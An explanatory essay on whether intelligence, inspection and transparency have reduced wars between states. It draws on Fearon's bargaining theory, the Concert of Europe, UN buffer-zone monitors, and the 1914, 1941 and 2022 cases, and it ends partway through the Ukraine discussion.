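# Whether transparency and intelligence have reduced war between states: the historical evidence

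## How information could prevent a war

Governments have long tried to make war less likely by learning more about one another. They recruit spies, launch reconnaissance satellites, admit foreign inspectors to their bases and publish intelligence about a rival's military preparations. Some also conduct much of their politics in the open, where foreigners can watch. The historical evidence, from the crises of the 1890s to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, is mixed on whether any of this has kept the peace between states.

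Transparency is the degree to which outsiders can learn about a state's forces, plans and internal debates, whether or not that state consents. Intelligence is information about another state that a government collects and interprets, usually in secret. Disclosure is a government's deliberate release of intelligence to the public, allies or the adversary.

Fighting destroys things that both sides value. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that ending beforehand and save the lives and money. Why they fight instead is a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) put in its standard form. A government's belief that its aim is worth a fight explains why it prefers war to the existing terms, but not why the two sides miss a settlement that both would prefer to war. Because fighting is destructive, such a settlement normally exists. Governments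 sometimes look for one. In 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### A prize worth 100

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. Both believe that A has a 55% chance of winning. A therefore expects war to be worth 55 minus 10, or 45, and prefers any division that gives it more than that. B expects war to be worth 45 minus 10, or 35, so it prefers any division that gives A less than 65. Both sides are better off with any division that gives A between 45 and 65 than with war. This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

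Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 70%, it will demand at least 60. If B puts A's chance at 40%, it will concede at most 50. Their different estimates leave no deal that both would accept, even though a war would waste 20.

A deal that both sides would accept exists if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. If A's estimate is p, B's is q, and their costs are a and b, then A will accept no less than p − a and B will give no more than q + b, so a deal requires p − q ≤ a + b. In the example, the combined costs are 20 percent of the prize and the estimates differ by 30 percentage points, so no deal exists.

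Information can prevent a war without being perfect, but it has to bring the two sides' estimates close enough together for a deal. How close depends on what a war would cost. If fighting cost each side only two points, a five-point disagreement would be enough to rule out a deal.

The rule also implies that successful spying can eliminate a possible deal. Suppose both sides again start with an estimate of 55%, but A steals B's defence plans and raises its estimate to 80% without B suspecting. A now demands 70, while B still offers no more than 65. They can no longer reach a deal, even though A's estimate may well be more accurate than before.

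Fearon's argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize or balance it with payments elsewhere. He considers neither assumption very demanding, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the first. Information alone also cannot remove every cause of war. A state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to restraint later, so a declining neighbour may attack now even if it understands the situation perfectly. A large advantage from striking first can make any promise of peace just as hard to trust.

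### Why states do not simply tell each other

A's 70% and B's 40% cannot both be right. Fearon argues that if both governments reason well, the disagreement must come from private information, something one side knows about its own strength or will to fight that the other does not, because rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate. In practice, two general staffs can read the same evidence differently because war is hard to predict. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when states disagree about their relative strength, attributed much of that disagreement to national moods. Fearon sets such cases aside because he wants to know whether rational states could fight. They still matter for judging the practical value of intelligence, since new facts do little to change the views of a government that has stopped weighing them.

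Private information is only part of the explanation. Both sides lose by a war, which gives them a reason to share what they know, but each side's wish for good terms stops them. A weak state does better if its rival thinks it is strong, and if the rival gave way to every state that claimed to be strong, every state would claim it. Fearon shows that in a simple bargaining game, claims that a state can make without sacrifice do not change the risk of war. States also have reasons to hide their strength, because a good plan of attack may work only if the enemy has not prepared for it.

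Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, use a small model to show how a careful government can end up fighting under these conditions. They were answering critics who thought that rational states could not go to war out of shared optimism. In the model, using the numbers above, A is unhappy with its present share and will fight unless B offers enough. A knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, but B does not.

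B can offer 60, which A will accept whether it is weak or strong, and keep 40. Or it can offer 30. A weak A will accept that, leaving B with 70, but a strong A will fight, and war is worth only 20 to B. The lower offer gives B more on average whenever B thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60%. B can therefore reason correctly and still accept a risk of war of nearly 60%.

If B knew whether A was strong or weak, it would offer 60 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one, and there would be no war. But a weak A that had been passing for strong and collecting 60 would then get only 30, so it has a strong incentive to keep inspectors out.

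States can make their claims more believable by backing them with expensive or risky actions. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking a leader's standing at home, where backing down would cause political damage that scholars call audience costs. Such actions are informative only if a bluffer would hesitate to take them. Actions that create a real danger of war easily meet that condition, but this means a state may have to risk a war to show that it would fight one. Independent observation is appealing partly because a photograph of a missile site does not depend on the word of the government that built it.

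Fearon illustrates the problem with the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a sharper warning until 29 July. How much a franker exchange would have changed depends on Germany's aims, and one important school of historians holds that its leaders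 wanted the war.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is closer to the worked example because the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began at once. If "almost certainly" meant nine in ten, the estimates were about 40 percentage points apart. Japan had a far better intelligence service and a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. It also knew how much its own largely untested army had improved, which most European observers did not. Russia conceded little in the negotiations because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

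Japan's good intelligence did not prevent its war with Russia, and it probably helped Japan plan the attack. Russia was the side that had badly misjudged the situation. It might have helped if Russia had learned what Japan knew, but Japan had no safe way to share it. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

### Forces, plans and resolve

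The two cases involved different secrets. In 1904 Russia misjudged its opponent's forces, and in 1914 Germany misjudged its opponents' resolve, meaning how much loss a state will accept rather than give way. A state's plans are a third kind of secret, since a government can know about all the regiments across the border and still not know whether they are about to move.

The numbers and positions of a state's forces are the easiest to observe. Training and morale are harder to observe, and they were much of what Russia missed. Plans exist on paper and in a few people's heads, so a spy or an intercepted message can reveal them, but a government that discovers the leak can change them. Resolve is the hardest to observe because there may be no document that records it, and leaders themselves may not know how far they would go until the crisis arrives.

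This unevenness matters because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. An armoured division can defend a border or cross it, so a neighbour that counts the division correctly still has to guess its purpose. As Fearon points out, the dilemma does not explain war by itself, because two frightened states could still bargain. But it does mean that a neighbour that sees forces clearly and motives poorly can be reassured when the count is lower than it had feared, or alarmed when the count reveals a build-up that nobody has explained.

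Information reaches other governments through four main channels, which differ in who controls the information and who knows what has been revealed. In secret collection, by spies, intercepts or satellites, the observer chooses what to look for, and the observed state often does not know what the observer has found. Agreed inspection covers only what the parties have negotiated, but both sides know what the inspectors were able to see. In public disclosure, a government releases some of its intelligence, and others must decide whether to trust the selection. Domestic openness (a free press, parliamentary debates, contested elections) informs foreigners as a by-product of informing citizens, and the government only partly controls what they learn.

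*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) describes satellite reconnaissance as "public" espionage. Older kinds of spying had to stay secret to remain useful, but a satellite largely keeps its value even when the observed state knows it is overhead. That could matter for bargaining, because a government has less to gain from lying about how many missiles it has if it knows its rival has counted them.

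### Counting disputes

Wars between states are too rare to study easily with statistics, so researchers usually count smaller clashes as well. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* is meant to record every militarized interstate dispute (MID) from 1816 to 2014, meaning every case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A MID may be a single threat or a long series of clashes. Coders group incidents into one MID when they share participants, a location and at least one issue and are no more than six months apart. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, treat wars as the most severe MIDs, using the project's threshold of 1,000 battle-related deaths.

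Most statistical work on conflict compares pairs of states, typically year by year. Pairs are a natural unit for studying which states could observe which others. In 84.6% of the militarized interstate disputes that Maoz and colleagues examined, there was only one state on each side, so coding the pair is simple. The other 377 disputes are harder to code because a single dispute can break down into as many as 144 pairs. A program that matches everyone on one side of the 1991 Gulf War with everyone on the other will record Jordan as having started a dispute with the United States, although Jordan took no military action and was itself the target of American threats. Maoz and colleagues therefore researched each pair separately.

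*Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, from the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data because they do not meet the MID project's own criteria. A result that depends on a few dozen disputes could plausibly change with the version of the data.

A militarised interstate dispute also does not necessarily represent a failure of information. If states prove their resolve by mobilising troops, a dispute that stops short of war may be how one side convinced the other of its resolve. A finding that well-informed states have fewer disputes therefore does not show that they have fewer wars.

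### Wars that did not happen

The more serious difficulty is that averted wars leave little evidence. A government that judges its rival correctly and quietly makes a concession produces no crisis, and perhaps little more than a memorandum in an archive. Early and Gartzke make the related point that the effects of military technology in general tend to appear in the deals states make, so scholars who look for them in the fighting find little.

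This is one form of selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases available for study are not a random sample. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) shows that it can be badly misleading. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another against an attacker, and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the cases and accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most two successes.

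The two teams blamed each other's coding. Fearon explained their disagreement by how crises begin. A state that doubts the defender's will may issue a challenge without caring much about the prize, but a state that expects the defender to fight will do so only if it wants the prize badly. In the crises that occur, the most believable threats therefore tend to meet the most determined challengers, and they fail more often. This can be true even if believable threats prevent many challenges. Lebow and Stein discarded the cases with unconvincing threats, which left them with a sample skewed towards failure.

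Studying only crises can hide the effect of intelligence on war. If good intelligence helps states settle their easier disputes early, the remaining crises will be the ones it could not settle, and a historian who studied only those would keep finding well-informed governments on the edge of war. Single crises are also limited evidence. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that explaining why one particular dispute became a war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A detailed case can establish what leaders knew and how they reacted, but it is a poor guide to how often such knowledge determines whether war breaks out.

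States choose when to be open, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. A government that has already decided against war gives up little by admitting inspectors, and one that is planning an attack will usually refuse them. Inspection and peace would then occur together even if inspection had no effect. The same problem applies to concealment. Japan in 1904 kept its plans secret partly because it might have to use them, so a study that only compared secretive states with open ones would treat the approach of war as a result of secrecy.

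## Three views of what more information does

Scholars who accept that governments sometimes fight because they misjudge each other disagree about whether more information about a rival would correct the mistake. Optimists expect that it usually would, and that well-informed states therefore fight less. Pessimists reply that governments misread the information, or read it correctly and find a reason to attack. A third group thinks more information can reduce or increase the risk of war, depending on what is revealed, who learns it, and whether they can use it before the other side adjusts.

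### The case that information prevents war

Geoffrey Blainey gave the optimists their premise, though he was writing about war in general, not spying or inspection in particular. According to Jane Takes on History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022), he based *The Causes of War* on a study of how all international wars since 1700 started and stopped, looking for patterns. He argued that a diplomatic crisis becomes a war when the two sides hold conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. If both agree on which is weaker, the weaker one gives way. If they disagree, neither gives way, and fighting tests their strength as diplomacy could not. A 1973 Kirkus Reviews review of the first edition quoted his remark that war is "a dispute about measurements". Peace returns once the combatants roughly agree about who is stronger.

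Blainey concluded that an even balance of power, which leaves the most doubt about who would win, is more dangerous than a clear advantage for one side. He claimed that the historical record supported this. On this account, peace may simply mean that a weak state has recognized its weakness and submitted.

It is easier to find cases that fit the thesis than to test it. When two governments go to war, both usually have some hope of gaining by it, so a historian who starts from a war can nearly always find that the two sides disagreed about their strength.

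The historian John Lewis Gaddis came closer to claiming that governments could prevent wars by watching each other more closely. In his 1986 article *The Long Peace*, he asked why the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other in the four decades since 1945. He credited nuclear weapons, the division of power between two states, some tacit rules of conduct and what he called the reconnaissance revolution. Satellites let each government count the other's missiles, watch for signs of a surprise attack and check an arms treaty without sending inspectors. Gaddis thought the change might rival nuclear weapons in importance.

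He did not think that familiarity in general keeps the peace, since he also credited the remoteness of the two societies from each other. The main difficulty with his argument is that the superpowers acquired nuclear weapons and reconnaissance satellites within about fifteen years of each other, and a government that feared nuclear retaliation had reason to avoid war whether or not it could photograph missile silos. Researchers cannot separate the two causes by studying one long peace between one pair of states, which is why Early and Gartzke's comparison of many pairs is useful.

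The political scientist Ann Florini looked beyond the superpowers in her 1998 essay *The End of Secrecy*. She argued that new technology and a growing expectation that governments and companies should account for themselves were eroding secrecy, and that revealing conduct could be a way to regulate it. She also saw dangers, and Lindley (2005), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, counts her among the scholars who had begun to explore how transparency might worsen tensions or make bargaining harder.

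### Lindley's test at the Concert of Europe

Dan Lindley, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, tested the optimists' claims against historical cases. His 2006 manuscript, published as a book the next year, examines security regimes, which are institutions through which states cooperate to prevent war. His cases are four United Nations missions and the Concert of Europe, the series of great-power meetings that began at Vienna in 1814. Lindley paired most of his hopeful hypotheses with their opposites, such as "transparency prevents conflict" with "transparency causes conflict". He then traced decisions in each case to find out what the participants had learned and whether they had acted on it.

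His best example is the first crisis. At the end of the Napoleonic Wars, Russia held Poland with 200,000 troops and backed Prussia's claim to Saxony as compensation for Polish land that Prussia had lost. On 30 December 1814, Prussia's Prince Hardenberg said that a refusal to recognise the annexation would be "tantamount to a declaration of war". On 3 January, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty in which each promised 150,000 men if an attack came. The next day, Tsar Alexander asked the British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, whether the rumours of a treaty were true, and Castlereagh's answer left him in little doubt. Alexander stopped supporting Prussia's full claim, and Prussia settled for two-fifths of Saxony and some land on the Rhine.

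The tsar had learned something about his opponents' resolve within a day, because the negotiators were all in Vienna. Lindley thinks such a quick exchange would have been impossible under the older diplomacy, in which states dealt with each other two at a time. But the news calmed no one. Prussia gave way because it had lost its ally and faced three great powers, which is much closer to Blainey's view of peace than to the usual view, in which states discover that their fears were groundless.

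The evidence from the other crises is less clear. Revolts in Spain and Naples in 1820 led Austria, Prussia and Russia to sign a protocol endorsing force against revolutionary states. Britain refused to sign, so the meetings mostly made the disagreement public, though Lindley judges there was little danger of a great-power war anyway. After Belgium rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, French troops entered the country the following summer and stayed. The British ambassador in Paris, backed by his Austrian, Prussian and Russian colleagues, warned of serious consequences, and France withdrew in September. Lindley gives the formal conference only part of the credit, because it met in London while much of the persuading took place in Paris.

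The Greek revolt of 1821 is awkward for optimists because misinformation may have helped to keep the peace. Russia wanted to intervene against the Ottoman Empire on behalf of fellow Orthodox Christians. Prince Metternich of Austria sent Tsar Alexander exaggerated police and diplomatic reports about revolutionary plots across Europe, to convince him that the Greeks were the same kind of dangerous rebels, and Castlereagh agreed to send similar messages. By mid-1822 Alexander had decided against war. Some historians think he believed the reports, others credit his attachment to the alliance, and Lindley suspects that both played a part.

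Across the five crises, Lindley found three moments, one over Saxony and two over Belgium, when faster communication probably helped prevent a miscalculation. He found almost no sign that it relieved unwarranted fears, supposedly one of the main benefits of transparency. Tension often rose first, as governments discovered how much they disagreed, and fell when one of them backed down. None of the five crises ended in a war between the great powers, so the cases can show how information may have helped but not how often it fails.

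### Why buffer-zone monitors added so little

United Nations observers on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, are weaker evidence for the optimists than they first appear. They inspected 500 military sites every two weeks to check agreed limits on troops, tanks and guns, but Lindley visited them in 1996 and concluded that they told the two armies very little. At least two people told him that stray shepherds and their flocks accounted for 99% of the violations. Both armies already watched the ground better than the observers could, especially the Israeli one with its stations on Mount Hermon. Both also put some areas off limits to the observers, who were short of staff and equipment and gave their detailed findings only to the side they had inspected.

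The Golan was quiet because neither side wanted trouble there. In 1982, while Israel and Syria were fighting hard in Lebanon, Syria reduced its forces on the heights. Lindley finds it implausible that 1,200 UN soldiers explain that decision. He allows that the distance between the armies and the chance that the UN would identify an aggressor may have helped a little.

On Cyprus the UN patrolled a much narrower strip between Greek Cypriot and Turkish forces. These adversaries also knew a lot about each other. The UN had no agreed record of where the ceasefire lines ran, and when one side worked on a fortification, observers struggled to tell whether it was making repairs, which the rules allowed, or improvements, which the rules forbade. The two sides were also so suspicious of each other that people often discounted reassuring reports.

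The observers did better with small incidents. On 3 June 1996 Turkish forces shot dead a Greek Cypriot soldier named Panayi in the buffer zone. Up to ninety Turkish soldiers arrived, and one or both sides brought up machine guns and rocket launchers. UN investigators later established that Panayi had gone in to trade caps with a Turkish soldier, and explained that Turkish warning shots had kept UN soldiers from reaching him. Greek Cypriot newspapers began to write about their own army's poor discipline. Lindley reasonably gives the investigation some credit for the public reaction being milder than in 1993, when a similar death led to protests and a shootout. The investigation cannot explain the military stand-down, because the area was calm again by 8.45 that morning, before the investigators had established the facts.

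The UN's greatest successes with information came in Namibia and Cambodia, where it ran or supervised elections after long conflicts. Some Cambodians believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their votes to satellites. The UN countered such rumours by radio, and turnout reached 90% in Cambodia and 96% in Namibia. These campaigns aimed to reassure voters within countries that had few other news sources, so they are weak evidence about what keeps one state from attacking another.

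Lindley ended up modestly optimistic because transparency was often somewhat useful in his cases and seldom harmful. It worked best in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where few other sources compete with the monitor and the parties are uncertain about each other and somewhat biased, but not so biased that they reject whatever they hear. Major military rivals will often fall outside that zone because they already watch each other closely with their own satellites and spies, so extra observers add less.

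### The case that information fails or provokes

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) explains that even an accurate report may not change anyone's mind, because people interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. Suppose a photograph shows that a rival has withdrawn a division from the border. An official who thinks the rival is peaceful sees a gesture of goodwill, while a colleague who thinks it is aggressive suspects a trick or a budget cut. The same photograph therefore makes both more confident in their original views.

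Jervis thought this was understandable, because evidence about other governments is nearly always ambiguous, and an official who revised his whole outlook with each new report could not follow any policy for long. Scientists also keep good theories despite odd results. But a mistaken view can survive a great deal of contrary evidence. Governments also tend to assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious to others, so they take a rival's alarm as a sign of bad faith, which makes the security dilemma worse.

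The UN missions provide some support. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge, one of the armed factions, insisted that Vietnamese troops were still in the country. UN teams searched and found almost none, but the Khmer Rouge rejected the finding. Its leaders may have been too suspicious to believe it, or they may have believed it but found it useful to deny it. Outsiders can rarely tell which, and the difference matters because better evidence might eventually persuade someone who is sincerely mistaken.

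New information can still overcome expectations, however. Alexander changed course within days of learning about the treaty against him. An alliance that has promised 450,000 men is harder to explain away than the relocation of a division, so Jervis's argument is strongest where the evidence concerns motives. Jervis did not oppose transparency in general, and Lindley names him among the scholars who led the study of how the Concert of Europe used it to promote peace.

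Kristin Lord's *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency* (2006) makes a different objection, which applies even when governments have accurate information. Aftergood's *The Limits of Transparency* (2006) quotes the book's central argument. Some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, so clearing up misunderstandings will not end them. Better information about military forces may reveal a weak neighbour and "encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". Where states are hostile, openness makes the hostility visible, and each side hears and answers the other's threats in an increasingly hostile exchange. Lindley's review, *The Perils of Global Transparency* (2007), called the book the most pointed attack yet on the conventional view that transparency calms arms races and prevents wars.

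Lord's case studies in that book are the Rwandan genocide and information policy in Singapore, neither of which is a war between states. An earlier collection that she edited with Bernard Finel is closer to the subject because it covers seven international crises. Aftergood, who campaigned against government secrecy, raised the practical objection that governments still controlled so much information in 2006 that the harm from too much openness remained rather hypothetical.

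Fearon's account of bargaining also suggests a reply to Lord. If everyone can see that a state is weak, it can concede more to avoid a war, so its weakness should lead to poor terms more often than to invasion. The reply fails where the weak state cannot give what its rival wants, or where each concession would leave it too weak to resist the next demand. When one state is clearly much stronger than another, Blainey expects the weaker one to submit, while Lord fears that the stronger one will attack.

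### Who learns what, and when

The example of the disputed territory shows why some scholars expect more information to have no single effect. The same theft can rule out a deal, make it worse for B or leave it unchanged, depending on whether and when B discovers it. State A's secret theft of B's defence plans ruled out a deal because A raised its demands and B did not know why. If B discovers the theft too late to change its plans, both sides put A's chance of winning at 80%, and any division that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both than war. A deal is possible again, but on much worse terms for B. If B discovers the theft early enough to draw up equally good new plans, the estimates return to 55% and the range returns to between 45 and 65.

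Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study a related problem in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government with intelligence showing that another state has broken the rules may hesitate to release it because the offender could learn from the release and adapt. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a short review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, gives an example from their book. Germany published surveillance photographs showing evidence of mass graves in Bosnia, and Bosnian Serbs then destroyed the graves.

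Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease this dilemma if it can keep secrets. They drew on interviews and on data about how 106 organisations handle sensitive information. One of their cases is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes are not used for military purposes. The agency had relied on what governments declared about themselves, but after the discovery of a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, it began in the early 1990s to accept intelligence from member states about one another. Inspectors then saw more of the evidence, though the public saw less, and the agency could act on American information and insist on visiting further sites in Iran.

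This arrangement gives influence to whoever supplies the secrets. The United States shares more intelligence with the agency than any other state does, and Carnegie and Carson find that the agency has scrutinized American adversaries such as Iran more closely than allies such as Pakistan. Their research also measures whether states comply with rules, not whether they go to war, and catching a violator could either make an attack on it unnecessary or be used to justify one.

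The Cambodian peace talks show how openness can help one side more than another even before monitors arrive. The governing party, which had the most to lose from scrutiny, tried to keep the UN monitoring force small, while most of its opponents wanted a larger one. The Khmer Rouge asked for as much disarmament as possible because it knew monitors would find the government's troops more easily than its own scattered ones. Lindley concludes more generally that weak states, which may depend on bluffing, tend to have more to fear from transparency than strong ones.

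A mediator can also keep the peace by withholding information. In early 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, was trying to separate the Israeli and Syrian armies on the Golan. He usually passed on any proposal that a party felt strongly about, but this time the two sides were so far apart that he feared a full account would end the talks, so he did not tell Syria about Israel's plan of 27 February. The sides reached an agreement that spring. Lindley concludes that greater openness would have made it harder to reach, although he relies heavily on Kissinger's memoirs, which may be biased in favor of Kissinger's own decisions.

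The conditional view can fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it is useful only when its holders name the conditions in advance. Lindley does this for peacekeeping with the Goldilocks zone, and Carnegie and Carson do it for organisations that receive intelligence. Nobody has yet shown that either set of conditions applies to a crisis between major powers.

### Where the views part

Much depends on how often wars result from misjudged strength, the cause that information is best able to remove. If leaders have usually gone to war after badly misjudging how the fighting would go, Blainey's account gains support. If they have usually judged the odds about right, and fought because they could not trust a settlement or cared more about the prize than the losses, better intelligence would have changed little. If their errors have mainly concerned things that are hard to observe, such as resolve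 or what an ally will do, that would favour the conditional view, because governments would seldom make the kinds of mistake that satellites and inspectors are good at correcting.

Observation might deter an attacker by removing the hope of surprise, or it might help the attacker choose a target. Evidence that states fight less when they can watch each other would support the optimists, provided the comparison accounts for the wealth and strength of the states that own satellites. Lord's view would be supported by evidence that states are more likely to attack once they can see a neighbour's weakness. A conditional theorist would expect the effect to depend on which state can see the other, and whether the state being watched knows it.

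Surprise attacks are the hardest test for optimists, because a warning doesn't help a government that does not believe it. If Jervis is right, leaders will often have accurate reports and explain them away. Evidence against him would show that leaders mostly act on good warnings and that surprise comes from a lack of them. Successful warnings will be harder to find in the record than failed ones, because the attacker may quietly call off the plan. If leaders' belief in a warning depends on who gave it and how specific it was, the evidence would best support the conditional view.

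Optimists expect a government that learns it has exaggerated a threat to become less afraid and spend less on its military as a result. They would be wrong if the fear outlasted the correction, or if leaders became bolder on discovering that they were ahead. If the truth is alarming, nobody should expect it to calm anyone. The conditional view depends on whether accurate information reassures people mainly when the news is good and they have not yet staked their careers on the threat.

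The views also differ on whether governments settle crises better in public or in private. A public threat can be more believable because of its audience costs, but those costs also make it harder to withdraw, and the other side's public hears the threat too. Castlereagh told Tsar Alexander about the treaty in a private meeting, which may have made it easier for the tsar to back down. If leaders have mostly ended dangerous crises with concessions they hid from their own voters, the case for open diplomacy is weaker, but there is still a case for telling the adversary the truth in private.

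## How often wars begin with a misjudged military balance

Historians have no agreed count of the wars that governments started because they misjudged their chances, but they can compare what leaders believed before a war with how it went, and ask whether those leaders could have known better. Four well-documented cases are the war plans of 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Japan's attack on the United States the same year and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Each time the attacker expected an easier or shorter war than it got, but few of the mistakes were about things that satellites or inspectors could have revealed.

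### Counting forces and judging how they will fight

A government that has counted a rival's forces still needs a net assessment, an estimate of how the two sides' forces would fare against each other. This is much harder than counting, because it has to cover training, supply, leadership, allies and luck. *Calculations* (1992), a collection edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, covers how the major powers weighed their chances before the Second World War.

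During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact watched each other's armies in central Europe for decades, but the outcome of a war between them remained hard to predict. Davis (1988), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, argued that the result would depend on scores of factors. He wanted analysts to test a vast range of scenarios with human war games and detailed simulations, because simpler methods left out manoeuvre, deception and commanders' bad decisions. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, a review of the published methods for comparing armies, found high uncertainty in all of them, partly because analysts did not understand ground combat well enough.

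Statistical evidence supports this. Political scientists usually measure relative power with a capability ratio, which compares factors such as troops, military spending, industry and population. Carroll and Kenkel's *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarized disputes turned out. A score they built from the same data with machine learning did about ten times better, so simple comparisons miss most of the useful information in the data. Many of these disputes end without serious fighting, so predicting the winner of a full war may be easier or harder.

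### The war plans of 1914

The great powers knew the size of each other's armies fairly well in 1914, because conscription laws and military budgets were largely public and attachés attended manoeuvres. They were worse at judging what those armies would do. The historian Ernest May distinguished a rival's capabilities from its proclivities, meaning what it is inclined to do with those capabilities. He edited *Knowing One's Enemies* (1984), a collection on intelligence before the two world wars.

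France badly misjudged how Germany would use its reserves. The French general staff assumed that Germany would at first keep its reserve divisions, made up of men recalled from civilian life, out of the front line. Without them, Germany would have been too weak to hold Lorraine and also sweep widely through Belgium. Germany put them in the front line at once. French intelligence had obtained German documents before the war that pointed to this, but the French commander, Joseph Joffre, was committed to his own offensive in Lorraine and discounted them.

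Germany's planners expected to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, before Russia was ready. Russian troops entered East Prussia in mid-August, less than three weeks after Russia began to mobilise. The Germans beat them there, but their own advance in France failed at the Marne in September. One reason was that the German armies had outrun their supplies. Spying on the French could not have shown the German staff how far its own men could march. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting.

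It is hard to argue that better estimates would have kept the peace. Moltke and others feared that within a few years Russia, which was building railways and enlarging its army, would be too strong to fight. A more accurate picture of Russian growth might have made them more willing to fight at once. Moltke could have helped by pressing his doubts on the civilian leaders, but he did not need foreign intelligence to do that.

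### Germany's count of Soviet divisions

Germany's error in 1941 looks more like a simple undercount of enemy forces. On 11 August, seven weeks into the invasion, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already identified 360. He thought these divisions were badly equipped and often badly led, but complained that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Soviets replaced them with another dozen.

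Many of those divisions did not exist in June. The Soviet Union had millions of trained reservists and formed new units from them after the attack, so even perfect photographs of the border would have missed much of the army that Germany ended up fighting. German intelligence would have needed to know how many reservists there were and whether they had weapons waiting. Soviet secrecy made that difficult to learn, and German planners did not try very hard, because they expected the Soviet state to collapse. They had seen its army struggle against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, after Stalin had purged its officers. (Stalin's neglect of the warnings he received is a separate failure.)

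There is conflicting evidence about whether accurate estimates of Soviet tank strength would have stopped Hitler from invading the Soviet Union. The tank general Heinz Guderian had published a high estimate in 1937, and he claimed in his memoirs that Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would not have started the war if he had believed it. But in June 1942 a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded Hitler telling Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, that he would have thought a general mad for crediting the Soviets with 35,000 tanks, and that he would have attacked even if he had known how many they had. The recording is better evidence of what Hitler said than Guderian's memoirs, but Hitler was talking to an ally he wanted to keep in the war, so he may not have been candid.

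A third piece of evidence supports the pessimists. In spring 1941 the Soviets showed German engineers round their aircraft factories, apparently to impress them. According to post-war German accounts, the engineers reported that the industry was formidable, and Hitler concluded that he should attack soon.

### Japan attacks a stronger country

Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 despite having a good estimate of the military balance. That summer the government's new Total War Research Institute had a group of young officials and officers act as a cabinet and simulate the war. They concluded that Japan might win early victories but would lose a long war, because it could not match American industry or protect its shipping. They also expected the Soviet Union to join Japan's enemies near the end. In late August they presented these findings to the prime minister, Konoe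 Fumimaro, and the army minister, Tojo Hideki. Tojo answered that this was only a desk exercise, and that Japan had not been certain of beating Russia in 1904 either.

The United States had by then cut off Japan's oil, and waiting looked worse each month as the navy's stocks shrank. The American terms for restoring trade included a withdrawal from China, which the Japanese army refused to consider. Many Japanese leaders hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans, after losing the first battles, would settle rather than fight across the whole Pacific.

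Japan's leaders therefore misjudged Germany's prospects and America's resolve. Knowing how many shipyards America had could not have corrected either mistake. Public information about American resolve was also ambiguous. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives extended the service of drafted soldiers by a margin of one vote, and a Japanese reader could have taken this as proof that Americans would not support a long war. The attack on Pearl Harbor then did much to unite them.

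### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

In late 2021, governments could count the Russian troops near Ukraine without much trouble, but they disagreed about what the troops were for and how they would perform. Commercial satellites photographed them, and *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports a December estimate by American officials that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops near Ukraine and could raise the number to 175,000.

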